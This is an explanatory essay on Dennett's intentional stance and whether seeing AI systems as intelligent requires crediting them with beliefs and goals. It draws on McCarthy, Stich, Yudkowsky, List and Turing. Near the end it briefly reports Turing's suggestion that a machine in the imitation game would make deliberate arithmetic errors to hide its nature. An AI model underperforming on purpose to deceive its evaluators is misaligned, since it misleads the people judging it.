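# Whether we must treat AI systems as having beliefs and goals in order to see them as intelligent

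## What the question asks

The intentional stance is a way of explaining and predicting what a system does. The observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and expects it to act accordingly. People routinely do this with one another. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett named the practice in *Intentional Systems* (1971), where his main example was a chess-playing computer. Philosophers and AI researchers have since argued about how far we need the stance to explain and predict what programs do, and what it would show if we did. One question in this debate is whether anyone who judges an AI system to be intelligent must treat it as having beliefs and goals.

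Suppose a route-planning program sends a delivery van down the longer of two roads, and a woman watching it later learns that a flood had closed the bridge on the shorter one. "It knew about the bridge," she says, "and it wanted to get the parcel there by noon." She is praising the program's cleverness by attributing knowledge and a desire to it. The question is whether she could have seen the cleverness without doing so. She might have noted only that this van arrived on time and others did not, or she might have looked into the program and found that it checks a feed of road closures before it compares routes. People could dispute whether either discovery would have shown her that the program was clever, or only that it was effective or well built.

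### Intentionality and attribution

The states she credited to the program are about something, such as a bridge or a delivery by noon. Philosophers call this property intentionality, which is easily confused with doing things on purpose. Dennett distinguishes the two in *Kinds of Minds* (1996). People don't recognise a horse on purpose, but their recognition is still about a horse. The medieval philosophers who coined the term were thinking of an archer aiming an arrow, but a state can be about something that isn't there. An observer who mistakes a horse for a moose is in a state about a moose. Dennett uses the term broadly and finds the crudest form of aboutness in a lock and its key.

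Attribution is an observer's act of crediting a system with a mental state, whether or not the system has it. When the woman says that the program knew about the bridge, her statement alone establishes only what she attributes to it. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy set separate standards for when an attribution is legitimate and when it is useful. He considered it legitimate when it expresses the same information about a machine that it would express about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand the machine's structure, predict its behaviour or repair it. McCarthy thought attribution was most straightforward for machines of known structure, such as thermostats, but most useful for things whose structure people understand very incompletely.

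### Three stances toward an alarm clock

Dennett defines the intentional stance by contrasting it with two simpler ways of predicting behavior, and in *Kinds of Minds* he applies all three to an alarm clock.

Taking the physical stance means predicting a system's behavior from its physical state and the laws of nature. A dropped alarm clock falls for the same reason a stone does, and we can predict this from its weight and the law of gravity alone. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, adds the case of an alarm clock pumped full of liquid helium. Predicting its behavior requires physics, because the clock's design no longer determines what it will do.

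From the design stance, an observer predicts a system's behavior by assuming that its parts or program work as they should. Dennett imagines receiving a digital clock of an unfamiliar make. He looks over the buttons, presses a few, and expects a loud noise some hours later, without opening the case or measuring a voltage. McCarthy (1989), in *Review of three books by Daniel Dennett*, gives the example of a hotel guest, who typically never thinks about whether the clock by the bed is electronic or mechanical. Her predictions would still hold if the hotel exchanged one kind for the other, so McCarthy says that the design stance is not just an abbreviation of the physical stance. Predicting from the design stance carries some extra risk, because the clock may be broken or badly designed.

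When we take the intentional stance toward the alarm clock, we treat it as a servant. We explain its ringing by saying that its owner told it when to wake him, that it perceives the hour has come and believes it is time to make a noise, and that it wants to carry out its instructions. Dennett grants that the clock is so simple that this story is, strictly speaking, unnecessary, though an adult might well explain the clock to a child this way.

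In Dennett's intentional stance, an observer predicts what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent. She works out what it ought to believe and want, given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett's 1971 paper gives the example of a mouse that can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another. An observer who credits the mouse with beliefs about both, a desire for the cheese and a desire to avoid the cat can predict which way it will go without knowing anything about its brain or training. "Rational" here means only doing what best serves the agent's goals, given its constraints and the available information. The observer starts by assuming that the agent is perfectly rational and lowers her estimate if it behaves less rationally than she expected.

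Predicting what a thing will do from its design takes less work than predicting it from physics, and treating the thing as an agent takes less work still, but each step adds an assumption. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that the thing works as designed. Someone who takes the intentional stance also assumes that the design is good enough to produce the sensible action. The observer chooses which stance to take, so the stances do not sort objects into three kinds. The owner of an alarm clock can treat it as an agent at bedtime and as a collection of physical parts the next morning, when it has failed to ring, without contradicting himself.

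### Four claims that run together

Someone who says "you have to treat these programs as if they had goals" may mean any of several things, four of which matter here.

- The prediction claim: in practice we cannot predict or explain some AI programs without the intentional stance.
- The judgement claim: in practice we cannot judge an AI program's behaviour to be intelligent without the intentional stance.
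- Interpretivism: to have beliefs and desires is to be reliably predictable as a rational agent that has them.
- The claim of genuine mentality: some AI programs have beliefs and desires in the full sense in which people have them, whatever that turns out to require.

The claims about prediction and judgement concern what observers can do. Interpretivism is a theory of what belief is, in people as much as in machines. The claim of genuine mentality is about the programs themselves. It is easy to move from one claim to the next without noticing, but a person can accept the earlier ones without accepting the later ones.

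Suppose a dispatcher has only ever managed to predict where the route planner will send the vans by asking what it is trying to achieve and which closures it knows about. He therefore accepts the prediction claim. But when his manager asks whether the program is intelligent, he compares its delivery times with those of experienced human planners and answers yes based on those figures, so he rejects the judgement claim. He may be wrong to think that figures can settle the matter, but he can accept the first claim and reject the second without contradicting himself.

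His colleague thinks the figures show only that the program is fast. For her, a detour is clever when the planner has a reason for taking it, based on something it knows, and she can see this cleverness only by treating the program as having knowledge and reasons. So she accepts the judgement claim, but she can still reject interpretivism. Dennett describes a kind of realism on which having a belief is like having a virus, in that it is an internal matter of fact about which outsiders make educated guesses. If she holds that view, she thinks that treating the program as a believer is the only way to appreciate what it does, but that the program may turn out to have no beliefs.

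Interpretivism does not settle whether any given program has a mind like a person's. Dennett holds that a system is a believer in the fullest sense when the intentional stance predicts its behaviour "reliably and voluminously", so the quantity of predictions matters as well as their reliability. He considers a lectern that supposedly believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. The prediction that it will stay put is always correct, but Dennett does not count the lectern as a believer, because attributing beliefs and desires to it gives the observer no new predictive power. An interpretivist can say that the route planner does better than the lectern but still falls well short of a person, because treating it as an agent predicts only how it handles vans and roads. In 1971 Dennett called the rationality of the chess computer "pinched and artificial".

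The claims also don't follow from one another in the other direction. A person could believe that some program has genuine beliefs because of how it works inside, and reject interpretivism because it makes belief depend on predictable behaviour. The philosopher John Searle distinguishes real mental states from as-if ones. In McCarthy's summary, he sets no limit on what computers can do but denies that any of it counts as having beliefs.

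Dennett's own papers show how easy it is to confuse the claims. In 1971 he wrote that his definition of an intentional system does not say that such systems really have beliefs and desires, and that one could call the states "belief-analogues" and make the same predictions. Ten years later he argued that being predictable in this way is all there is to really believing something. He listed the 1971 paper among his earlier arguments for that position, though the position is hard to find in its text. Others have misplaced him in the opposite direction. An introductory textbook section called "The Intentional Stance" fairly reports that he thinks the stance is necessary for using a chess program to play chess, and that the player need not mean the attributions literally. But it then classes him with the eliminativists, who expect science to discard beliefs and desires. That is difficult to square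 with *True Believers*, where he calls belief a perfectly objective phenomenon.

### How strong a prerequisite

"Must" is ambiguous too. Attributing beliefs to a program might be logically required for predicting it or for judging it intelligent, so that no observer could do without it. It might instead be required only in practice, for observers with human limits, or it might be merely convenient.

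Hardly anyone argues that predicting a system's behaviour logically requires attributing beliefs and goals to it. McCarthy notes that someone with a program's complete listing can find out what it will do in any environment by simulating both, without using the concept of belief. He suggests that attributing mental qualities is perhaps never logically required, even for humans. Dennett describes a more extreme case, which he credits to the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which enormously intelligent Martians predict human behaviour particle by particle. They know days in advance what ink marks will record the close of the stock market, without attributing beliefs to any broker.

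Dennett concedes that the Martians might predict everything but replies that they would still miss something. A broker could order 500 shares with any of indefinitely many finger movements and sounds, and the market would carry on in the same way. An observer can find what those motions have in common only by seeing them as the act of someone who wants to buy shares. If Dennett is right, his reply seems to support the judgement claim more than the prediction claim, because cleverness might be one of the things a perfect predictor could miss.

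The prediction and judgement claims both contain the words "in practice", so they should be assessed as claims about what is required in practice. McCarthy's simulation might run a billion times too slowly to be useful, and the person with the listing usually cannot observe the program's state at a given moment. Dennett allows that even the cleverest engineers may be unable to keep a clear picture of a time-sharing computer or a space probe without thinking of it as trying and avoiding, wanting and believing. This kind of need varies with the observer, and better instruments could remove it. Dennett attributes it to human frailty and thinks it would be intolerable if the same machine were a believer for one engineer and not for a cleverer one. He answers that each observer is free to adopt the stance or not, while the facts about how well it would work are the same for everybody.

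Describing a thermostat as wanting the room warmer is merely convenient. Dennett calls it a handy crutch for people with little mechanical aptitude, and engineers can do without it. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, offers a way to tell when a mental explanation does more than that. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many sensory inputs. A purely physiological account is unlikely to find anything that unites those episodes and distinguishes them from the animal's other behavior, but the explanation "it was after food" does unite them. By contrast, one simple mechanism explains every time a thermostat's switch closes. We could also say that the thermostat perceived that the temperature was below 65 degrees, wanted it to be at 65, and thought that closing the switch would raise it, but this would not unite any events that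 the mechanism leaves separate. By this standard, a mental explanation of the alarm clock is also only a convenience. The route planner is harder to classify, and the answer may depend on how many kinds of obstacle it can get around.

### Belief, consciousness and the points of disagreement

Nothing so far involves feeling or experience. A woman who says that a program knew about a bridge is not saying that it is conscious. In 1971 Dennett left consciousness out of his definition of an intentional system, along with the system's material, origin and moral standing. He thought it much easier to decide whether a machine is an intentional system than whether it is conscious. McCarthy proposed attributing mental qualities one at a time instead of bundling them into a concept of mind, because the machines of his day had only a few such qualities each, and different machines had different ones.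 He expected that intelligent behaviour would not require love or hate. He also declined to answer critics who say that a machine has no mental qualities unless it also does some further thing. Someone who holds that real belief requires consciousness has a reason to doubt the claim of genuine mentality, but that view has no bearing on whether the dispatcher can anticipate his route planner by any other means.

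The positions differ on two questions. The first is whether an observer can judge a program's behaviour to be intelligent without attributing beliefs and goals to it, for example by looking at its results or at how it works. The second is whether a successful attribution shows that the system has beliefs, or only that somebody has found a good way of predicting it. The dispatcher and his colleague disagree about the first question but could still agree on the second.

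## The argument from practical necessity

In 1971, Dennett used a chess computer to make the best-known argument that we need the intentional stance in practice. He puts the reader in the place of the computer's opponent, who wants to predict its next move, and considers which of the three stances would help.

The physical stance would work in principle. The opponent could trace the effects of the energy that his typing puts into the machine, through every component, and predict the reply it will print. Dennett calls this a pointless and herculean labour, because a computer has more critical physical variables than any person could handle. People do take the physical stance toward computers, but mostly when something simple has gone wrong, as when they predict that an unplugged machine will do nothing.

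The design stance looks more promising, but Dennett says that the best chess programs of 1971 had already become too complex for even their own designers to view in this way. Someone who takes this stance works through a program's instructions to find the move it is designed to make. They can do this at several levels of detail, treating the smallest parts as transistors, as multipliers and dividers, or as routines that generate strategies and test their consequences.

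The opponent's best hope of predicting the machine's move is then to ask what the best move would be. He assumes, as in the design stance, that the machine will work as designed, but he also assumes that the design is good, so the machine will choose the most rational move open to it. This lets him try to work out the move from the board, without knowing how the program finds it.

To predict what a computer will do, Dennett asks what would be most rational for it to do, given its goals, constraints and information. In chess the main goal is checkmate, and winning pieces and defending one's own are lesser goals. The constraints are the rules and the starting position. The information includes where the pieces stand and may include facts about the opponent. Dennett's player wonders whether the machine has information about his inability to see four moves ahead and his weakness for exchanging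 knights and bishops. If some of the machine's information is false, the player should predict the move that would be best if it were true.

### A position with 29 legal moves

Suppose a woman is playing White against a program, and the game begins 1 e4 e5 2 Nf3 Nc6 3 Bc4 Nd4 4 Nxd4. The program moved a knight to the middle of the board, and White's knight captured it. The only black piece that can take White's knight is a pawn. The rules allow the program 29 moves: fifteen with pawns, five with a bishop, four with the queen, three with its remaining knight, and one each with the king and a rook.

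Someone who knew only the rules would have a 1 in 29 chance of guessing the program's reply. White can do much better by assuming that the program's goal is checkmate and that, as a means to that, it tries not to fall behind in pieces. She also assumes it has the information that her knight is on d4 and that a knight is worth about three pawns. If the program takes the knight, the two sides are level again. Each of the other 28 moves leaves it a knight behind with nothing gained in return. So she predicts with confidence that the pawn will take the knight, even though she knows none of the program's code.

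Most positions are less predictable. In *True Believers* Dennett says that a typical position offers very many legal moves but perhaps half a dozen with any merit. If White could narrow the 29 moves to six but not choose among them, her chance of guessing right would rise from about 3 per cent to about 17. That would help her plan, but she would still usually guess wrong. Dennett accepts this limit and thinks it applies to people too. We can't predict a stock trader's exact purchases by treating him as a rational agent, though we may be very confident that he won't buy utilities today.

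The same position also shows why the program's information matters. Suppose White mistyped her last move, telling the program that her knight had captured the pawn on e5. If the knight were really there, moving the queen to g5 would be tempting, because it would attack both the knight and a pawn. On the actual board, that move passes up a free knight. Anyone who saw the program play it should check what the program had been told before deciding that it plays badly. Dennett says we do the same with people. When somebody does something we didn't expect, we first suppose that he hadn't heard, doesn't know English, or cares about something else, and we question whether he is rational only later.

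As long as the program's information matches the board, White can look for Black's best move without thinking about what the program believes. She has to keep track of its beliefs only when they might differ from the facts. This is easy to overlook in chess because both players can see the whole board.

### Predicting from habit

Someone might object that the three stances don't exhaust the options. A player who had watched the program play a thousand games might notice that it nearly always recaptures, and predict the pawn move from that habit alone. The psychologist B. F. Skinner hoped to predict animal behavior similarly, from lawlike connections between stimuli and responses, without referring to belief.

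Dennett answers that such laws appear to work only because the experimenter's box leaves the animal with one sensible thing to do. Suppose a mouse has learned to take four steps forward and press a bar with its nose for food. If the law connected a stimulus with a set of bodily movements, the mouse would still take four steps and jab at empty air when the bar was moved an inch further away. We expect it to take a fifth step. Skinner's followers could restate the law in terms of the effect achieved instead of the movement made. But under that law, a man trained to press the button under the longer of two pictures should be immune to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter than it is. We can reliably predict that he will choose the line he believes is longer.

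These examples are evidence against laws that connect crude descriptions of stimuli with crude descriptions of movements. They may not rule out a statistical method fitted to a very large record of a program's play, which might detect subtler regularities than Skinner's. Dennett's 1971 conclusion was about what was manageable at the time.

### From predicting a move to calling it intelligent

Dennett asserts the prediction claim. He writes that a physical system can be so complex, and yet so organised, that we find it "pragmatically necessary for prediction" to treat it as if it had beliefs and desires. He does not assert the judgement claim. He says a chess player can always refuse to take the intentional stance toward the computer and instead accept its checkmates, but he doesn't discuss whether such a player could still see that the checkmates were clever.

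The step from the prediction claim to the judgement claim requires a further premise about what "intelligent" means. The natural premise is that calling a move intelligent means judging it good relative to the mover's goals and information. An observer can't do that without supposing that the mover has some goals and some information, and Dennett thinks that anyone who supposes this has already attributed something very like beliefs and desires. He imagines a sheik who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but knows no English. The sheik possesses the information in it in one sense, but he can't use it, whereas a chess computer has to be able to use its information to choose a move. If this is right, an observer who judges a move to be intelligent has taken the intentional stance, whether or not she would put it that way.

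The premise has a good deal in its favor. White works out what it would be best for the program to do, and she can use the result to predict the move beforehand or assess it afterward. The premise also accounts for cases in which the quality of a move doesn't match the intelligence of the mover. A device that picks legal moves at random would take the knight about once in 29 tries. When it did, its move would be as good as the program's, but hardly anyone would call the device clever, because it didn't choose the move for any of the reasons that made it good. Conversely, bringing the queen to g5 was a bad move on the actual board, but reasonable for a program that had been told the knight was on e5.

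The premise is not obviously true, because it requires the goals to be the mover's, and an observer might instead judge the move by the aims of chess without supposing that the program wants anything. Taking the stance is also not enough for judging a system intelligent. Dennett applies it to clams, which he describes as keeping their shells closed until they are convinced that the danger has passed, and to apple trees, which he describes as cautious about concluding that spring has come. A person who predicts a clam's behaviour in this way has not judged the clam to be intelligent. The stance is therefore at most one part of the judgement, and the observer still has to consider how difficult the problem was and how well the system coped with it.

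The procedure may also seem circular, since the observer starts by assuming the rationality she is supposed to be assessing. Dennett's account partly answers this worry. The observer revises the assumption when the program plays badly, so a program that keeps making the predicted good moves has passed a test it could have failed. But Dennett agrees that none of this explains intelligence. A theorist who describes part of a system as sending messages or giving commands has taken out a "loan of intelligence", because something must be clever enough to understand them. The theorist must still find a mechanism that does the job without a further understander inside. White can learn from her prediction that the program plays well for its goals, but not how it does so.

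The textbook *Computers and Thought*, in its section *The Intentional Stance*, ties the necessity to using a chess program for its intended purpose. It says we would find it "difficult or even impossible" to play a good game using only the other two stances. "Difficult" is a much weaker claim than "necessary". A beginner can use a chess program by making any legal move, though he will lose. He needs the stance to play well, because that depends on anticipating the program's replies. The textbook therefore gives a practical reason to care about the prediction claim, but no separate argument for the judgement claim.

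### McCarthy's thermostat

McCarthy approached the subject as a program designer who had to find faults in his programs. He thought that attributing mental qualities to machines could be legitimate and useful, even if it was perhaps never logically required. But he added that a reasonably brief statement of what we know about a machine's state may require mental qualities "or qualities isomorphic to them", meaning qualities with the same structure under other names. An engineer who avoids the word "belief" and instead refers to a stored estimate that guides action and may be mistaken has probably changed only the vocabulary.

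Several of McCarthy's reasons for attributing beliefs would hold even for a person who had the complete program and could run it. Beliefs and goals may yield general statements about the program's behaviour that no finite number of simulations could establish. They may be easier to understand than the code, and they may be the best way to say how one program differs from another. They also help with repairs, because someone can diagnose a fault as a false belief and then examine only enough of the program to find how it represents that belief and what caused it. He calls all these reasons epistemological, since they arise from limits on our ability to acquire and use knowledge.

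McCarthy also noticed that mental descriptions differ from other high-level descriptions of machines. A programmer can ignore transistors because the values of the variables in her program completely determine its outcome. A description of a system's beliefs and goals always leaves something out, so we can't fully predict what the system will do from that description alone. McCarthy therefore expected attributions of belief to be available when a program listing is no help, but not to be as dependable as one.

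In his most notorious example, he wrote in 1979 that machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs, a remark that Searle later used against him. McCarthy returned to the example in *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983), a popular article based on the earlier paper. He quotes an electric blanket's instructions, which warn against putting the control on a radiator because it will "think" that the whole room is hot and make the bed too cold. McCarthy says that the manufacturer could have left off the quotation marks. The control can have only three beliefs (that the room is too hot, too cold, or all right), so it does not, for instance, believe that it is a thermostat.

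McCarthy admits that most people don't need the word "think" to understand the blanket. If thermostats were all we had to think about, he says, we wouldn't bother with the concept of belief, just as we wouldn't bother with the concept of number if we only dealt with zero and one. He uses the thermostat because we know how it works and can check what it means to say that it has beliefs.

*The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* also distinguishes good anthropomorphism from bad. McCarthy thinks we should ascribe human characteristics to a machine when this lets us say something we can't say as conveniently in another way. A user who shouts that his terminal hates him and bashes it is being silly. But a bank customer who says that the cash machine won't pay out because it knows his account is empty is saying something useful, since he has to treat the machine as knowing such things to get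 money from it in future. McCarthy also imagines a household climate controller that weighs the preferences of everybody in the room. A person who finds the room too warm might suspect that the controller is trying to cool it but has a stuck valve, that it ranks Grandpa above her, that it has confused her with Grandpa, or that it has forgotten what she likes. Each suspicion suggests a different response, and a child who could never read the technical appendix could understand them all.

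"As conveniently" supports a claim of convenience better than a claim of necessity. McCarthy makes stronger claims elsewhere in the article. He predicts that long before machines match human ability, there will be many that we can understand only in mental terms. He also argues that if a machine may do something we haven't thought of but could later explain by a goal, we have no choice but to say that it "is trying" or to use a synonym. But that explanation already refers to a goal, so the argument doesn't show that we need such words unless we couldn't have explained the behaviour any other way.

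### Martians and copied programs

A perfect physical predictor, such as Dennett's Martians who predict Wall Street particle by particle, would not need the intentional stance to say what will happen. Dennett replies that the Martians would miss real patterns in human behaviour, and he then imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and an Earthling who both watch Mrs Gardner answer her telephone. She asks the caller whether he is really bringing the boss to dinner within the hour, and tells him to pick up a bottle of wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will soon stop on the drive and two people will get out, one holding a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but he has to calculate every turn of the journey, including the braking that avoids a collision five miles from the house. The Earthling's success would look like magic to anyone who lacked the intentional stance.

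Dennett himself points out a flaw in the story. A Martian who enters a contest with an Earthling is already treating his opponent as someone who believes his own prediction and wants to win. Dennett concludes that beings who theorise and communicate must at least see themselves as having beliefs and desires. This may well be true, but it shows only that the Martians have these concepts. They could still predict the car's arrival without using them. The objection therefore succeeds against the view that prediction logically requires the stance, but it doesn't affect the prediction claim, which is about observers like us.

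A second copy of the chess program is a harder case to dismiss than a Martian. If the program involves no chance, White could enter the position into an identical copy, wait a few seconds and read off the reply. She would need neither physics nor any idea of what the program is trying to do. McCarthy's warning that a simulation may be a billion times too slow doesn't apply here, but his point about general statements still holds. She can learn from the copy that the program will take the knight in this position, but no number of such trials will establish that it recaptures whenever it would otherwise be behind, or explain why it does. We therefore need the stance more for explanations and general expectations than for predicting a single output, at least if we have a copy to run.

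### Wrong change at the lemonade stand

The philosopher Stephen Stich argues that people's irrationality is a devastating problem for Dennett. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich, 2011), written when Dennett had been developing his view for about a dozen years, takes an intentional system to be ideally rational, meaning that it believes everything that follows from its beliefs and wants only what it ought to want. People often fall short of this. An astronaut sends his craft into a spin because he made a mistake in a hand calculation, or because he forgot about an asteroid he could see through the window. A man with a severe chocolate allergy buys a chocolate bar and eats it. We explain such behavior by beliefs and desires every day, and Stich argues that we could not do so if these had to be the beliefs and desires of an ideally rational agent.

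Stich also thinks that Dennett misdescribes what we do when a prediction fails. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little in change, Stich supposes that the boy isn't yet very good at sums, not that he believes a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat. According to Stich, we look for hidden beliefs and motives when somebody makes a mistake that we can't imagine making ourselves.

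Dennett had tried to meet this kind of objection in 1971 with a comparison to poor chess players. Suppose that a large population of them make three illegal moves a game on average without noticing. We would say that they play our game and break its rules, not that they play a different game that permits three illegal moves. Dennett thinks that believers fall short of the norms of rationality in the same way. To predict their actual lapses, he argues, we must stop talking about belief and move to the design or physical stance. Stich replies that we can coherently describe a man who has miscalculated his account balance in ordinary terms, and that we are still describing what he believes.

 

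Stich's case is stronger on everyday explanation, but his examples do little to weaken the claim about prediction, since his explanations of the astronaut and the chocolate eater still attribute beliefs and desires. He wants to remove from Dennett's notion of an intentional system both its overemphasis on ideal rationality and its instrumentalism, which treats beliefs and desires as useful fictions for predicting action. He would then use the result to give a better account of our ordinary notions of belief and desire. Prediction requires dropping only the assumption that the agent will do the best possible thing. A chess player who knows that a program looks only three moves ahead may set a trap that closes on the fourth. She combines this fact about the program's design with its goal and its information to predict which move will seem best to it within that limit.

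Dennett recognised that such corrections make predictions more cumbersome. If the observer has to allow for too many failings, she might as well work from the design. The stance is most useful for systems that usually do well and make familiar kinds of mistakes. A system that did brilliantly on one problem and failed without warning on a similar one would be much harder to predict this way, even if its average performance were high.

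### Opponents stronger than the observer

White can predict the computer's best move only if she can find it. Dennett noted in 1971 that a prediction may fail because the computer is better than he is at working out the optimal move. At the time this was a minor caveat. According to a history of computer chess in *Chess and Informatics*, programs first beat club-level players in the 1960s. The grandmaster Garry Kasparov recalls playing 32 chess computers at once in Hamburg in 1985 and winning every game. In 1997 he lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue by 3.5 to 2.5. An ordinary player often can't find the move that such a strong program will make, so the method seems to fail with the very programs whose play is most impressive.

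In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell from their moves which of them is better. In any position, he would guess that either man would play the best move he himself could find. The game can still test his belief that Kasparov is the better player, because that belief leads him to put more probability on final positions in which Kasparov has won.

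His other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, but he is confident that they will arrive, and he would be as confident if they had started from another house. He needs to know only that the friend wants him to catch his flight, plans competently and knows the city well. So the stance still yields predictions about a stronger agent, but they are predictions of results, based on a goal and general competence instead of a detailed list of beliefs.

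One reader of the post objected that we can also predict that a pinball will end up in the hole without knowing its path, and asked whether that makes gravity a genius. Another answered that knowing the chances of each bounce is enough to predict where the pinball ends up, whereas knowing the chances of each of Kasparov's moves isn't enough to predict that he will win. That can't be quite right, because somebody who knew the chances of every move by both players in every position could in principle calculate the chance of a win. But no observer knows all those chances, and Yudkowsky's own guesses about the next move are the same for Kasparov as for Mr G. He knows instead that Kasparov is trying to win and is good at it.

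A more serious difficulty is that we can often predict the result from other evidence. A reader pointed out that a thermostat set to 20°C lets us predict a room's temperature, though not when the heating will come on, and that the same is true of every control system. We can make this prediction from the design stance, by assuming that the thermostat works. Similarly, someone who knew that Deep Blue was built to win at chess, or that it had beaten better players, could predict that it would beat an ordinary player. The prediction claim is therefore weakest where it concerns only whether a very strong program will succeed. It has more support when we want to know why the program gave up a rook ten moves before the end. Even a much weaker player may be able to understand that move afterwards by asking what the program gained by it.

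### Language models and agents

*The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, an online essay posted in May 2024 in memory of Dennett, follows his reasoning closely and applies it to large language models. We can describe a language model as layers of a neural network running on graphics cards, but this hardly helps anyone trying to get a useful answer from it. Nor can we rely on the design as we would with ordinary software, because developers train the model to find a solution by itself instead of coding the solution into it. The essay adds that the best models' outputs are in practice indistinguishable from a person's, and concludes that the intentional stance is "practically indispensable" for evaluating language models by their behaviour.

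Since evaluating a model includes deciding how capable it is, this comes closer to the judgement claim than anything in Dennett's chess example. The support for it is uneven. The essay observes that researchers already describe models as knowing, reasoning and aiming at things, and concludes that this is the best framework for explaining what models do. But researchers' use of this language shows only that they find it convenient, not that they couldn't have compared the models' answers with an answer key.

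Dennett said that the intentional stance should be useful when we doubt that we can predict a system from its physics or design and have reason to think that it is well designed for its goals. Language models plainly meet the first condition for most users. The second is harder to apply, because somebody has to say what the goals are. In chess, the rules determine the goal. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* says that a model's goal depends on the task it has been given, but also that its broader goal is to model text. These two goals can lead to different predictions. If many people have written the same mistaken claim about history, a system whose goal is to continue text plausibly might repeat the mistake, while one whose goal is to answer correctly would avoid it.

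Two readers of the essay raised further doubts. One argued that we take different stances toward thermostats and people, since each stance comes with many small assumptions that we have learned to fit to the case. We would have to learn a new set for language models, and until we did, we could predict much less from the stance than the essay suggests. Another argued that the stance fails where the models have what he called "shocking gaps" in their understanding, such as when they fabricate answers. This is a more awkward form of Stich's problem, because we know what it is like to be bad at sums and can allow for it in a boy selling lemonade, but we have no such familiarity with a language model's mistakes. Only tests can show how often those mistakes make our predictions fail.

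In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), the philosopher Christian List applies the argument to AI systems that act, such as self-driving cars and automated traders. He argues that we would not adequately capture what these systems can do if we attended only to their algorithms. Similarly, he says, engineers could not do without talking about software applications, even though everything a computer does consists of electricity flowing through chips. He says that taking the intentional stance toward an AI system "may be explanatorily necessary", which is a more cautious claim than Dennett's about chess computers.

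List also treats the practical indispensability of talk of beliefs as evidence that a system really is an agent, just as the success of explanations in terms of gravity is evidence that there is gravity. In his view, indispensability does not make the system an agent, just as a driving licence indicates that its holder can drive but is not what makes them able to. Jerry Fodor and Lepore's *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?* quotes a 1987 sketch by Dennett of an emerging consensus that draws a different conclusion, on which talk of beliefs is "practically indispensable" although, strictly speaking, there are no such things as beliefs.

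List's most practical argument concerns the demand that AI systems be explainable to their users. Users tend to ask why a system did one thing and not another, such as why a car failed to stop at a junction or why a trading system made a trade. Describing the algorithm rarely answers such questions in terms they can follow, but describing what the system took to be true and was trying to achieve often would. List suggests that this gives designers a reason to build systems with stable states that play the roles of beliefs and goals. The intentional stance would then work well on those systems partly because their designers had built them to fit it.

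## Turing's view that intelligence depends partly on the observer

Dennett and List both treat successful prediction as a reason to describe a machine as an agent. A 1948 remark by the British mathematician Alan Turing seems to conflict with this. He thought that we feel little temptation to see intelligence in a machine if we can explain and predict what it does.

The remark comes from *Intelligent Machinery*, a report Turing wrote for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. Its last section is titled "Intelligence as an emotional concept", and the philosopher Diane Proudfoot quotes the main passage in full in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*. Turing held that whether we regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on our own "state of mind and training" as on the properties of the object. We are unlikely to see intelligence if we can explain and predict the behaviour,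 as with a clock, or if there seems to be little plan behind it, as with a pair of dice. Two people can therefore watch the same machine carefully and disagree about it. One considers it intelligent, and the other doesn't because he has "found out the rules of its behaviour".

### From the paper machine to the imitation game

Turing proposed a small experiment based on this idea. Hardly anyone had access to a computer in 1948, so he used a "paper machine", a person following a program's instructions with pencil and paper. Two of the participants, A and C, are rather poor chess players. A third, B, works the paper machine, and Turing advised that B be both a mathematician and a chess player so that he can work fairly fast. C sits in another room and plays against either A or the paper machine, and Turing thought C might find it quite difficult to tell which. Turing said he had done a less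 idealised form of the experiment. Elsewhere in his report, he wrote that anyone who plays against a paper machine has the definite feeling of a contest with "something alive".

Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) extended the game from chess to conversation. In the first version, an interrogator sends typed questions to a man and a woman in another room and must work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then gives the man's part to a machine and asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. On the usual reading, the other player can now be a person of either sex, and the interrogator must say which player is human. Turing proposed the game to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss.

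The typing conceals the machine's appearance and voice, since Turing did not want to penalise it for its "inability to shine in beauty competitions". The interrogator can ask about almost anything. In one sample exchange, the witness is asked to add 34957 to 70764, pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing doesn't remark on the error, but he says later that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because its accuracy would otherwise give it away.

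### Proudfoot's reading

Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*, argues that by "emotional concept" Turing meant what philosophers now call a response-dependent concept, one whose correct application depends partly on how suitable observers respond to the thing. The standard example is colour. On a response-dependent theory, a thing is red if and only if it looks red to normal observers in normal conditions. The light coming from its surface is not enough by itself to make it red. Proudfoot's reading differs from the usual one, which takes the imitation game to be a behaviourist test, on which a machine is intelligent if it behaves as an intelligent being would.

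Anyone who applies this to intelligence has to say which observers and conditions are suitable, and Proudfoot finds both in Turing's rules. The conditions are those of an imitation game with no limit on topics. The observer is an average interrogator, which excludes experts on machines. She drops the "only if", because Turing allowed that a machine might think in a way so unlike ours that it would fail the game. She also restricts the formula to the actual world, to exclude an impossibly large table of ready-made replies. In substance, her version of Turing's criterion is this:

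*A computer thinks, or is intelligent, if it appears intelligent to an average interrogator who plays an unrestricted imitation game with it in the actual world.*

In *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'*, Proudfoot (2022) gives several reasons for rejecting the behaviourist reading. The imitation game measures how often the interrogator goes wrong, and she may go wrong because she is gullible or because the programmer was lucky. The behaviourist reading also makes the game's design hard to explain, because a behaviourist might test a machine by setting it problems, without hiding it, making it deceive anyone or giving it a human rival. Finally, Turing wrote in 1948 that an object's properties only partly settle whether it is intelligent. A machine's behaviour is one of those properties, so on his view it can't be sufficient for intelligence.

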